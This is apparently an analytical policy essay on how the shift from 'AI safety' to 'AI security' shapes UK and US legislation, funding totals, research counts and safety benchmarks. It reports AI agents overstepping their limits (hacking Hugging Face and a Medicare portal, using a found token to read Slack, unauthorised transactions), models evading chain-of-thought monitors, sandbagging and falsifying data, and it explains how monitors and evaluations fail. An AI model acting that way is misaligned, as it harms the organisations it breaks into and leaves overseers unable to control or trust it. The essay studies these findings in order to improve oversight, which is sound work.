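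On 12 October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would "explore" strengthening parts of the bill to better protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI. The risks it named included loss of control, which it described as autonomous systems evading human oversight. Officials would also look at how to identify and report near misses, and would work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators concerned.

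*UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that there would be amendments, but the government had committed only to considering them. It published no draft clause with the announcement, so the loss-of-control duty was at that point an intention.

If loss of control over AI entered British law through a bill about cyber defence, that would still be remarkable, and it would be some evidence that the security label can help safety work gain acceptance where it would otherwise struggle to.

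Given the dates, the new label is unlikely to be the only reason ministers floated adding a loss-of-control duty to the bill. Officials were treating AI as a cyber-security matter well before AISI changed its name. DSIT's *Government response on cyber security for AI* records that the department asked for views on the subject between May and August 2024, a period that spanned a change of government. The name changed in February 2025, 20 months before ministers floated the addition. If the new vocabulary had been enough, they could have put such a duty in the bill when they introduced it.

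The AI agent incidents fit the timing much better. Muncaster links the government's plans for responding to rogue agents to a series of cases in which frontier models hacked organisations, including governments, during testing. One of OpenAI's agents got into Australia's Medicare portal, and nobody detected and disclosed it for months. A minister who wanted to respond quickly already had a suitable bill in Parliament. The security label may have made using that bill feel natural, but a minister could have made the same choice if the institute had still been called the "AI Safety Institute".

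A law doesn't need a particular label to impose duties about loss of control either. California put "evading the control" of a developer into a law about transparency, and the EU put loss of control into a chapter with both "safety" and "security" in its title. Using cybersecurity law would change who has which duties. The American laws mostly bind developers, while a British cybersecurity law would more naturally bind the operators of essential services, who may know very little about the model inside a product they bought.

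Companies commenting on the plans raised this problem. Carla Baker of the security firm Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered, what counted as "frontier" and how the law defined "incidents". She also wanted operators to monitor agents as they run, since a duty to report is little use if nobody notices an incident for months. Richard Wainwright of Okta, which sells login software, wanted kill switches to be considered for the bill. Including them would bring back a version of the shutdown requirement in SB 1047, this time as a cyber security measure.

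A cyber bill would also miss some cases in which a developer loses control of an AI agent. Suppose an agent copies itself out of its developer's computers and starts earning money through fraud, without affecting a hospital or a power station. Californian law could cover this if the losses might exceed $1 billion, because theft by false pretence is one of the crimes it lists. A law that protects essential services might not apply, even though the developer would probably be the first to know that the agent had escaped.

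## Effects on funding

Unlike legislators, funders often don't define the terms they use. A funder names a programme, researchers describe their projects in the same terms to win grants, and whoever later adds up the grants reports the total under that name. A researcher studying why image classifiers fail on blurred photographs could have applied to an "AI safety" programme in 2024 and an "AI security" programme in 2025 with the same experiments, changing only the first paragraph of the application. In the totals, money would then appear to have moved from one field to another.

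Renaming an institute has the same effect on a larger scale. In *Security Matters*, Sims reports the launch of Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research, which had an initial £8.22 million to improve the country's cyber resilience. The AI Safety Institute was one of its partners. When that institute became the AI Security Institute a few months later, its much larger budget also came under the heading of security, without any additional spending.

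### One package, two names

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced a package of AI spending. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes it as a plan to expand funding for AI safety, while CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* calls it AI security funding.

The items with fixed sums in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) total £621 million. Two thirds of that goes to biosecurity (£165 million), cyber defence (£130 million) and AISI (£120 million). The rest funds robotics companies, chip designers, regional mayors and research on the economy, among other things. CNA's article lists all of this and says only that the package is "largely" about threats, but a reader who saw just the headline would overestimate the security spending by about half.

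The share for catastrophic risk is even smaller. AISI's £120 million is 19% of the package, and AISI also studies ordinary crime. The new biosecurity laboratory will use AI to detect biological threats, which could save many lives whether or not AI helped to create the pathogen. The cyber programmes will use AI to find and fix weaknesses. For the laboratory and the cyber programmes, "AI security" means security that AI provides, rather than protection from AI or of AI systems.

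OpenAI and Anthropic also offered the biosecurity project up to £200 million in credits for using their models. This is more than the government's contribution, but the credits are hard to compare with cash because the companies set the prices of their models.

Similar problems affect much larger sums. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a $25 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation among new commitments to "resilience", society's ability to withstand harm from AI. However, technical work on AI resilience is only one of several causes the pledge covers. The report also says that known spending on resilience is small compared with investment in AI, and gives $33.9 billion as private investment in generative AI in 2024. Spending on resilience can only be small by comparison if most of the $25 billion goes to other causes or arrives over many years.

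### AISI's budget and grants

The taskforce that became AISI started in 2023 with £100 million. When ministers founded the institute, they promised to keep funding it at its 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided it could show that it needed the money.

The June 2025 Spending Review, the first after the change of name, gave AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. This was part of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, which Highways Magazine says covers 2026–27 to 2029–30. If AISI's share covers the same four years, it comes to £60 million a year. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms that the Chancellor, John Healey, included an extra £120 million for AISI in his Budget. This would increase the £240 million by half, but HM Treasury did not say when AISI would receive the extra money.

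Before it was renamed, AISI opened a programme on "systemic AI safety", which offered seed grants of up to £200,000, and up to £4 million in total, for projects on safeguarding societal systems. The first fund under the new name had the same maximum grant. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* lists the fund's aims as hardening critical industries, preventing misuse, and ensuring "oversight and control" of highly capable systems. Of these, only the last would be unusual in a conventional security programme.

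The Alignment Project, which AISI launched in July 2025, is larger and closer to the catastrophic-risk sense of AI safety. My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* describes it as research to keep advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial to society". By February 2026 it had over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Because the total includes contributions from companies, charities and other public bodies, adding it to those funders' own totals would count some of the money twice.

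One of the partners is Canada's institute, which still has "Safety" in its name. The two governments are evidently paying for the same research despite using different terms.

### Public money in the United States

Congress provided up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute in its spending law for 2024, and about as much for CAISI in the law for 2026. Dropping "safety" from the name therefore seems to have made little difference to funding. Both sums are small next to the £60 million (about $80 million) a year that the UK's AISI receives, though NIST can also pay for this kind of work from its general budget.

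The US National Science Foundation (NSF) used "safe" in the engineering sense for its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme, which excluded work on attackers. In 2023 it announced $10.9 million of awards. One of its partners was Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that supports AI research mainly because it fears a catastrophe. The NSF could therefore classify a grant as engineering while Open Philanthropy classified the same grant as protection against catastrophe.

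By 2025, some people seeking federal money were using a different name for the field. *Expert Survey* (2025) calls it "AI reliability and security" and urges Congress and agencies such as NSF to fund its most promising areas directly. The survey classed an area as tractable if $10 million over two years would bring substantial improvements. It also argues that more people would use AI if it were more reliable, which might appeal to officials who dislike the word "safety".

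Federal spending records are a poor way to check whether "safety" or "security" attracts more funding. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025) draws on 40,514 notices of funding opportunities from 2009 to 2024 and identifies 407 awards that fund AI or encourage grantees to use it. The notices revealed AI grants that the spending records had missed, so a count depends on how officials worded each document. Trump's order to write "Super Intelligence" may make this worse, because searches of newer notices for "artificial intelligence" could miss some of them.

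### The largest philanthropic funder

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its programme on "potential risks from advanced AI" is now called "Navigating Transformative AI", a title that no longer mentions risks. Its staff still used "safety" for research grants in February 2025, when they invited proposals for about $40 million of "technical AI safety" research.

*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's 2023 spending on AI safety at $46 million and compares it with the $330 billion that investors could mobilise by using 1% of the assets they manage to encourage "responsible AI". The second figure is about 7,000 times the first, but it is hypothetical and covers a different and probably much wider set of activities. The paper acknowledges that the two aren't comparable.

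The table shows the sense in which each of these calls used its main term.

| Call | What it was for | Closest sense |
|---|---|---|
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (2023) | Learning systems that work safely in use | Safety, engineering |
| AISI, systemic safety grants (2024) | Safeguarding societal systems | Safety, all harms |
| Open Philanthropy, technical AI safety (2025) | Understanding and controlling advanced models | Safety, catastrophic risk |
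| AISI, Challenge Fund (2025) | Misuse, critical industries, oversight and control | Security, national security; partly safety, catastrophic risk |
| AISI and partners, Alignment Project (2025) | Keeping advanced AI under human control | Safety, catastrophic risk |

### How much AI research is safety research

Many people quote estimates from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO's definition, which it calls "broad by design", covers research on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in the real world. ETO assumes that the people who build a credit-scoring system don't intend it to discriminate illegally, so research on biased lending counts. An article on how AI might eventually destabilise some kinds of government does not count, because the effect is too indirect. The definition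 combines the engineering sense with much of the all-harms sense, but it could leave out some research on how humanity might gradually lose control.

ETO also excludes research that uses AI to solve safety problems in other fields, such as detecting cyber intrusions. Most of the biosecurity and cyber defence in the British package would not count as AI safety under this rule.

To apply the definition, staff labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then wrote rules, many of them based on keywords, and kept those that were right about at least 74% of the articles they flagged. ETO used these rules to label a larger set of articles, trained a classifier on those labels, and ran it on English-language AI research.

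ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, including clusters on algorithmic fairness and gender bias. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 2% of all AI research. ETO's newer data for 2019 to 2024 include 11,829 safety articles with an American author, or 21% of the total, which implies a total of about 56,000.

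The American figures in ETO's two releases are hard to reconcile. In the earlier release, Americans had contributed to 30% of about 45,000 articles, or about 13,500. The newer release drops 2018 and adds 2024, and the field was growing, so the number should have risen, but it fell by more than a tenth. ETO probably changed its classifier or its data between the two releases, so it would be risky to measure the field's growth by the difference.

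Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a much narrower definition, counting only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Silva used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. A second pass removed papers in which such work was only a side issue. That left 2,182 papers, about 3% of the total. The share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

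Just under 3% of the papers in the collection that Roytburg and Miller used to study co-authorship counted as purely about safety. The three estimates are similar, but they cover different research. ETO's total includes work on gender bias, and Roytburg and Miller's includes a lot of ordinary work on robustness, while Silva tried to exclude both.

Estimates for individual companies are less certain. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to classify each publication by its title, so it cannot identify safety papers with uninformative titles. It also cautions against comparing Google DeepMind directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, because DeepMind's figures come from an index of papers and the others' from posts on company websites.

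### The same papers in two senses

Silva found 4,317 of Roytburg and Miller's papers in the larger collection, so two teams have classified the same set. Roytburg and Miller had sorted them into 1,882 on safety, 2,091 on ethics and 344 on explainability. Silva's model put 27.3% of the safety papers in its "frontier safety" class, along with 4.7% of the ethics papers and 19.2% of those on explainability. The number of frontier safety papers is therefore

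$$0.273 \times 1{,}882 + 0.047 \times 2{,}091 + 0.192 \times 344 \approx 678$$

The same method gives the totals for wider definitions.

| What counts as AI safety | Papers | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|
| Everything Roytburg and Miller included | 4,317 | 100% |
| Silva's frontier safety, ethics and reliability classes | About 3,450 | 80% |
| Silva's frontier safety and ethics classes | About 2,620 | 61% |
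| Silva's frontier safety class | About 680 | 16% |

The all-harms sense includes research on discrimination, privacy and unreliable models, and about 3,450 papers fit it. Silva's model classified the remaining 870 or so as having no such focus, often because they used safety vocabulary in another technical sense. The frontier class, the closest available match for the catastrophic-risk sense, contains only one in five of the 3,450 papers. If every paper cost the same, a funder that reported spending $100 million on AI safety in the all-harms sense would have spent about $20 million on frontier safety.

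Even that figure is probably too high for this set of papers, because it comes from the first pass, which deliberately kept doubtful cases. The second pass confirmed only 69% of the frontier safety candidates in the whole collection. The class also includes all general interpretability research and much of the work on tricking chatbots into breaking their rules, whatever harm the researchers had in mind.

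Silva suggests a far lower figure for research on catastrophic risk. Of the 2,182 confirmed safety papers, only 28 (1.3%) were mainly about control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. This count seems too strict, because it leaves out 113 papers on scalable oversight, one of the original "Concrete Problems". The sample also includes only conference papers, so it misses preprints, forum posts and company reports, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears.

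Silva's main concern is racism, and the results suggest that a broad definition of safety may not lead to funding for research on bias. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. This is partly because the classification rules usually put studies of social bias in the ethics class. But Silva also checked the wording of 254 papers on race, regardless of class, and only three described racial harm in the language of safety. A researcher on racial bias who sees a call for "AI safety" proposals might reasonably conclude that it does not cover their work.

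Silva argues that the risks named in AI companies' safety policies influence which evaluations people build, and that those evaluations influence which research gets funded. This is plausible, but the study counted papers rather than grants, so it doesn't test the effect on funding.

### Whether "security" brought in the money

The £240 million for AISI came four months after its change of name. But both the ministers' promise of continued funding and the action plan that the money was to implement date from when it was still a "safety" institute. The new name may have made the promise easier to keep, but there is no public evidence that the government would otherwise have broken it.

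The 2026 incidents are a better explanation for the extra £120 million. AFP's report in The Straits Times links the package to growing concern after security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a common programming language. The PHP flaws came too late to explain much of a package this size, but the earlier incidents had been public for weeks or months.

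The Budget also gave £40 million to a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to what Professional Security calls "rogue agentic incidents". The government probably would not have set up the unit if there had been no such incidents. The unit has "security" in its name, but an AI agent that ignores its limits is one of the oldest concerns in AI safety.

HM Treasury doesn't name any of these incidents in its announcement. It argues that Britain will only get the economic benefits of AI if its infrastructure and businesses can withstand attacks. The word "security" suits that argument, and perhaps the label helped officials put AISI in the same package as biosecurity and cyber defence. But AISI might have received more funding if it hadn't been competing with them.

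Some evidence suggests that AISI redirected its grants. Its programme on societal systems was worth up to £4 million, while the Alignment Project has attracted nearly seven times as much, though partly from other funders. Funding therefore moved towards the catastrophic-risk sense of "safety" after AISI dropped the word from its name. Kyle's decision to exclude bias may explain why some social topics received less support, but he could have done that without renaming the institute.

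Paper counts can't yet show much about the effect of the new names, because most of the research published in 2025 began before Britain or the United States renamed its institute. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of Silva's collection while frontier safety grew, but their share fell to 4.2% at the machine-learning and language conferences.

No study appears to isolate the effect of the label on funding. Canada, Japan and Singapore offer a possible comparison, because their institutes kept "safety" and faced the same incidents in 2026. If their budgets grow about as fast as AISI's over the next two years, the word "security" probably had little effect. If AISI's budget grows much faster, the label becomes a more plausible explanation, though Britain's larger ambitions in AI testing could also account for some of the difference.

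## Effects on what counts as progress against catastrophic risk

Funders and ministers usually judge safety work by test scores, and the people who design a score decide what "safety" means in it. They choose the hazards, write test cases for each one, decide what counts as a failure and set the weights. A composite score then adds up the results:

$$C = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_n s_n$$

Each $s$ is the score on one hazard, and the weights $w$ add up to 1. If the designers leave a hazard out, its weight is zero, so the composite stays the same however bad that hazard becomes.

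Including a hazard in a safety score doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice when it gets worse. In an invented example, a company's score gives a weight of 0.75 to refusing harmful requests and 0.25 to staying within authorised limits. Its old model refuses 80% of harmful requests and stays within its limits in 98% of tasks. For the new model, the figures are 96% and 90%. The overall score rises from 84.5% to 94.5%, even though the new model exceeds its limits in 10% of tasks, up from 2%.

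$$C_{\text{old}} = 0.75 \times 80 + 0.25 \times 98 = 84.5$$

$$C_{\text{new}} = 0.75 \times 96 + 0.25 \times 90 = 94.5$$

The composite score rises by ten points, although the new model oversteps its limits five times as often. The score would stay above its old level until the model overstepped in half of all tasks. The company could truthfully call the new model safer in the content sense, even though someone worried about loss of control would call it more dangerous.

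The simplest remedy is to publish the two results separately. Weighting them equally would not fix the problem, because the score would still rise, from 89 to 93. Publishing only the worse result would not fix it either, because that result also rises, from 80 to 90.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

A safety score can also rise without any work on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether common safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. If they do, a company can train a larger model, get better safety scores as a by-product, and advertise those scores as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing and think it can happen without intent to mislead.

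Their method has three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each test to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test dominated because its scores were more spread out.
2. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation. Each model's total on it became its capability score. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, for example, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.
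3. They ran the same models on safety benchmarks, reversing some scales so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the safety scores and the capability scores.

A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. If $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, then, when there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

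Suppose five models rank in the same order on both lists, except that the third and fourth swap places. The correlation is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$, or 90%. The average correlation between the capability tests was 67.5%, and Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people or an AI judge like the answers ("alignment") | MT-Bench; Chatbot Arena | 78.7%; 62.1% |
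| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Hard questions for research on scalable oversight | GPQA; QuALITY | 77.7%; 88.8% |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval; CrowS-Pairs; BBQ (ambiguous questions) | 33.2%; 28.5%; −37.3% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Behaving ethically in adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
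| Not just telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and hacking | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks mostly tracked capability. The ethics results depended heavily on the design of the test. More capable models were better at recognising what was moral, but they behaved worse in adventure games and flattered users more.

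A change of formula can have the same effect. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, where lower is better. If $c$ is the model's confidence and $p$ the share of answers it gets right at that confidence, the score is the average of

$$(p-c)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24, while one that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model gets a better (lower) score. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure based on the first term alone.

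Ren and colleagues also found that developers had used a benchmark in a way its designers did not intend. The BBQ bias test includes questions whose answers are clear from the text, as a contrast with the ambiguous questions that reveal bias. Scores on the clear questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind presented them as a safety result.

A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. If more capable models give fewer dangerously wrong medical answers, patients are safer, even if no safety researcher contributed. Ren and colleagues ask the narrower question of which problems will remain as models grow, because those need separate research. That is a sensible way to choose research topics, but a regulator who wants to know whether a product is safe has less reason to care where the improvement came from.

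WMDP tests weapons knowledge and gives a better score for fewer correct answers. Its correlation of about −85% with capability therefore means that it tracks capability as closely as the "alignment" benchmarks do, but in the opposite direction. Ren and colleagues consider the test resistant to safetywashing because a company can't improve its score by training a more capable model, but it could do so by training a model with less knowledge.

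The sample also has only 26 models, so a measured correlation of 33% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to above 60%, and the bias benchmarks may not belong in the "low" category. Self-interest seems unlikely to explain the results, since Dan Hendrycks, a senior member of the team, helped create both ETHICS, which did badly, and WMDP, which did well. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since changed how they train models to resist attacks, so the figures are best treated as describing models of that period.

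### Content and control in one system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a table that lists some of its content results alongside its findings on alignment, monitoring and dangerous capability.

| Subject | Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Safe replies to severe biology requests | 94.3% | 99.8% |
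| Content | Refusals of severe biology jailbreaks | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Content | Safe replies in difficult chats about hacking | 98.3% | 97.0% |
| Alignment | Tries to get round a warning or a barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Alignment | Attacks a planted target outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Alignment | Causes harm in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Monitoring | Controls its written reasoning when told to | 16.1% | 60.9% |
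| Monitoring | Caught when told to underperform and hide it | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |
| Capability | Targets broken in a test of sandbox security | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

The content and alignment results mostly improved, so a composite of them would rise, but the monitoring results got worse. OpenAI monitors a model partly by having another model read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts. Astra is better at controlling what it writes there, and often writes less. In most of these tests, OpenAI had told the model to evade the monitor, so they measure its ability to evade more than its inclination to. But when OpenAI ordered Astra to attack the planted target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, without asking it to hide anything, Astra wrote less and the monitor caught fewer attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught all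 the attacks.

Astra's hacking ability rose too. It is OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A model that oversteps less often but could do more damage when it does may be safer or more dangerous overall, and neither measure is enough to determine which.

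How much people use the model also matters. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with each model and looked for serious oversteps, such as deleting data without permission. Its monitor flagged 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for its successor, Astra. If employees gave Astra a little over twice as many tasks as they gave Sol, the number of serious oversteps would return to its old level despite the lower rate.

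Outside testers were cautious about the alignment results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one exercise, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. AISI ran simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its behaviour.

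Two cheaper models in the same family provide a rough check for safetywashing. GPT-6 Luna did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on every practical biology test that OpenAI used for its "High" threshold, yet it refused 73.8% of high-risk biology jailbreaks, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it never attacked the planted target. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that target in 59.6% of cases in an updated version of the test. Greater capability can't explain either improvement, so the new training methods probably do.

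The jailbreak figures exaggerate the gain, because OpenAI chose prompts designed to beat its earlier models and Luna tends to refuse too much. But half of the prompts came from an attacking model that was not used in training, which makes it less likely that the new models had simply learned to recognise familiar attacks.

### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six areas. It grades "current harms" and "existential safety" separately, but both count toward a company's overall grade. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4), with a B− for current harms and a D+ for existential safety. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a C− for current harms and an F for existential safety.

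The overall grade hides some of this difference. Weighting the six areas equally would give Anthropic a total close to the published one. Under that weighting, a fall from D+ to F in existential safety would lower its total by about 0.22 points, and it would still have a C+ and rank first. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* warns that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs, and recommends using them to compare how vendors govern themselves.

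Seven experts, including David Krueger and Stuart Russell, set the grades, and the Future of Life Institute averaged them. Existential safety was the weakest area across the industry. The reviewers doubted that studying a model's internal workings or reading its chain of thought would be enough, since "detection is not prevention". They considered evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so the grades could not reflect the incidents that followed.

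The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks by how they arise: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects. Each category contains both ordinary and extreme harms. For instance, malicious use includes fraud and biological weapons, and malfunctions include unreliable answers and loss of control. The report discusses these topics separately and gives no grades or overall score, so an improvement in one can't mask a decline in another. But policymakers then have to decide for themselves which risks matter most.

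### The Hugging Face break-in and the shelved model

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a real company outside the test. As with the stray password, nobody had asked for anything harmful, so a refusal test would probably have given no warning.

A test of hacking ability could have shown that the agents could break into a well-defended system, but not that they would do so without being asked. OpenAI traced the incident to difficult problems in ExploitGym, itself a test of hacking ability, in which a model proves that it has exploited a flaw by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. If the scorer checks only whether the model has the flag, a model that gets it by attacking the scoring system looks more skilled than one that honestly fails.

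The planted-target test in the table above measures the right behaviour. It gives a model some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and places a second flag in the surrounding test equipment, which the model has no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol pursued the second flag in more than half of cases. But OpenAI built the test after the break-in, so it shows only what such a measure could have revealed beforehand.

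The same exercise produced evidence about cooperation between agents. In a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, 43% included speculation about other agents and how to contact them, compared with under 4% for Astra. A benchmark that tests one model at a time and looks only at its final answer would miss this. OpenAI admits that its newer tests still don't measure whether agents working for the same user contact each other, though it has seen them do so.

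The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging. In September, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI shelved the model's planned public release after internal tests showed that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The tests measured the relevant behaviour, and the company acted on the results. Good scores for refusing hateful or sexual requests would have been irrelevant to this problem. However, outsiders know about the failed tests mainly from press reports, so they can't easily check how bad the results were or whether an earlier model would have passed.

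Incidents also led Anthropic to raise its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after companies disclosed how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Two months earlier, Anthropic had found that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as its predecessor on harmful requests, child safety and bias. Those earlier tests were not designed to predict a change in the risk estimate, and their results did not suggest one.

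### Whether content work helps against catastrophe

People who work on content safety can answer that their methods also help against much worse harms. The evidence for this is good in the case of misuse, because companies train models to refuse offensive requests and requests for biological weapons in much the same way. The rise in refusals of severe biology jailbreaks is progress against catastrophic risk if models also refuse them in real use.

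Work on hostile prompts also helps with agents, because an agent that ignores hidden instructions is harder to turn against its owner. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker that writes both jailbreaks and prompt injections hidden in emails or web pages. In an outside test of prompt injection, attackers with 15 attempts per scenario succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

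It is less clear that content training makes an agent respect its limits when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI teaches its models general principles through many examples of mental health, prompt injection and common sense in agent work. Astra improved in all three areas. But OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained on only one kind of example, so it is unknown whether the mental health examples improved Astra's behavior as an agent.

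GPT-5.6 Sol's results are evidence against relying on any such effect. The model gave safe replies in 98.3% of difficult chats about hacking, slightly more than Astra, but it attacked the planted target in over half of the relevant cases. Someone who judged safety by the chats would have preferred Sol, although it was the more dangerous of the two models.

Another argument is that the experience institutions gain from policing abuse may also help them reduce catastrophic risk. Trust-and-safety teams know how to detect abuse in large volumes of traffic, rank the alerts and call in a human. OpenAI now has a similar system to catch misbehaving agents, which pages employees who can stop the work. The resemblance makes the argument plausible, though OpenAI doesn't say it borrowed the design from content moderation. However, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers counted Anthropic's constitutional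 classifiers, which are filters built from written rules, among the constructive attempts at existential safety, but judged these attempts "entirely inadequate".

### What security tests measure

Security specialists are used to looking for the worst case, and this makes their measures demanding. In OpenAI's tests with adaptive attackers, a model passes only if it resists every attempt. Suppose that each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. The model resists 99% of attempts, but an attacker who tries 100 times will succeed with a probability of

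$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

An average refusal rate of 99% would conceal this. Security tests are also fairly resistant to safetywashing. Among the "security" benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied, several older tests tracked capability, but resistance to jailbreaks did not improve as models became more capable. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of hacking requests in its jailbreak tests, up from 59%, and this increase probably reflects real work on defences.

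Tests built around an attacker can miss harm that nobody intended. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra found the service's secret access token and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. There was no attacker, and the user wanted nothing improper. In the simulated office work, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the relevant cases, even when it had instructions on when to ask for approval.

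Security specialists can cover some of these cases if they treat the AI itself as a possible insider threat, like an employee who misuses a password. They can limit its access, record its actions and test whether it oversteps. OpenAI does this, and designed its protections against harmful hacking by Astra to work whether the cause is a malicious user or the model itself.

The gradual loss of human influence is harder to fit into a security test. OpenAI found one kind of gradual drift in its "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra that handle a succession of jobs. When it increased the number of tasks between the first and the last from five to ten, moderate violations of the agent's authority rose from 8.6% to 19.7% of samples, with no severe violations. A test with a single short task would have missed the increase, but each violation was still a separate event that a monitor could flag.

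People can also lose influence without any violation. A town council could let a model summarise planning applications, then recommend decisions, then make the routine ones. Even if officials approve every step and the model does exactly what they ask, after ten years the council might have no staff who can judge a difficult application without it. Neither a jailbreak test nor a test of whether the model respects its limits would detect this. Researchers could instead record how often officials overrule the model, or ask officials to decide some cases without it. AISI could take on such work, but it would have to test the officials as well as the model.
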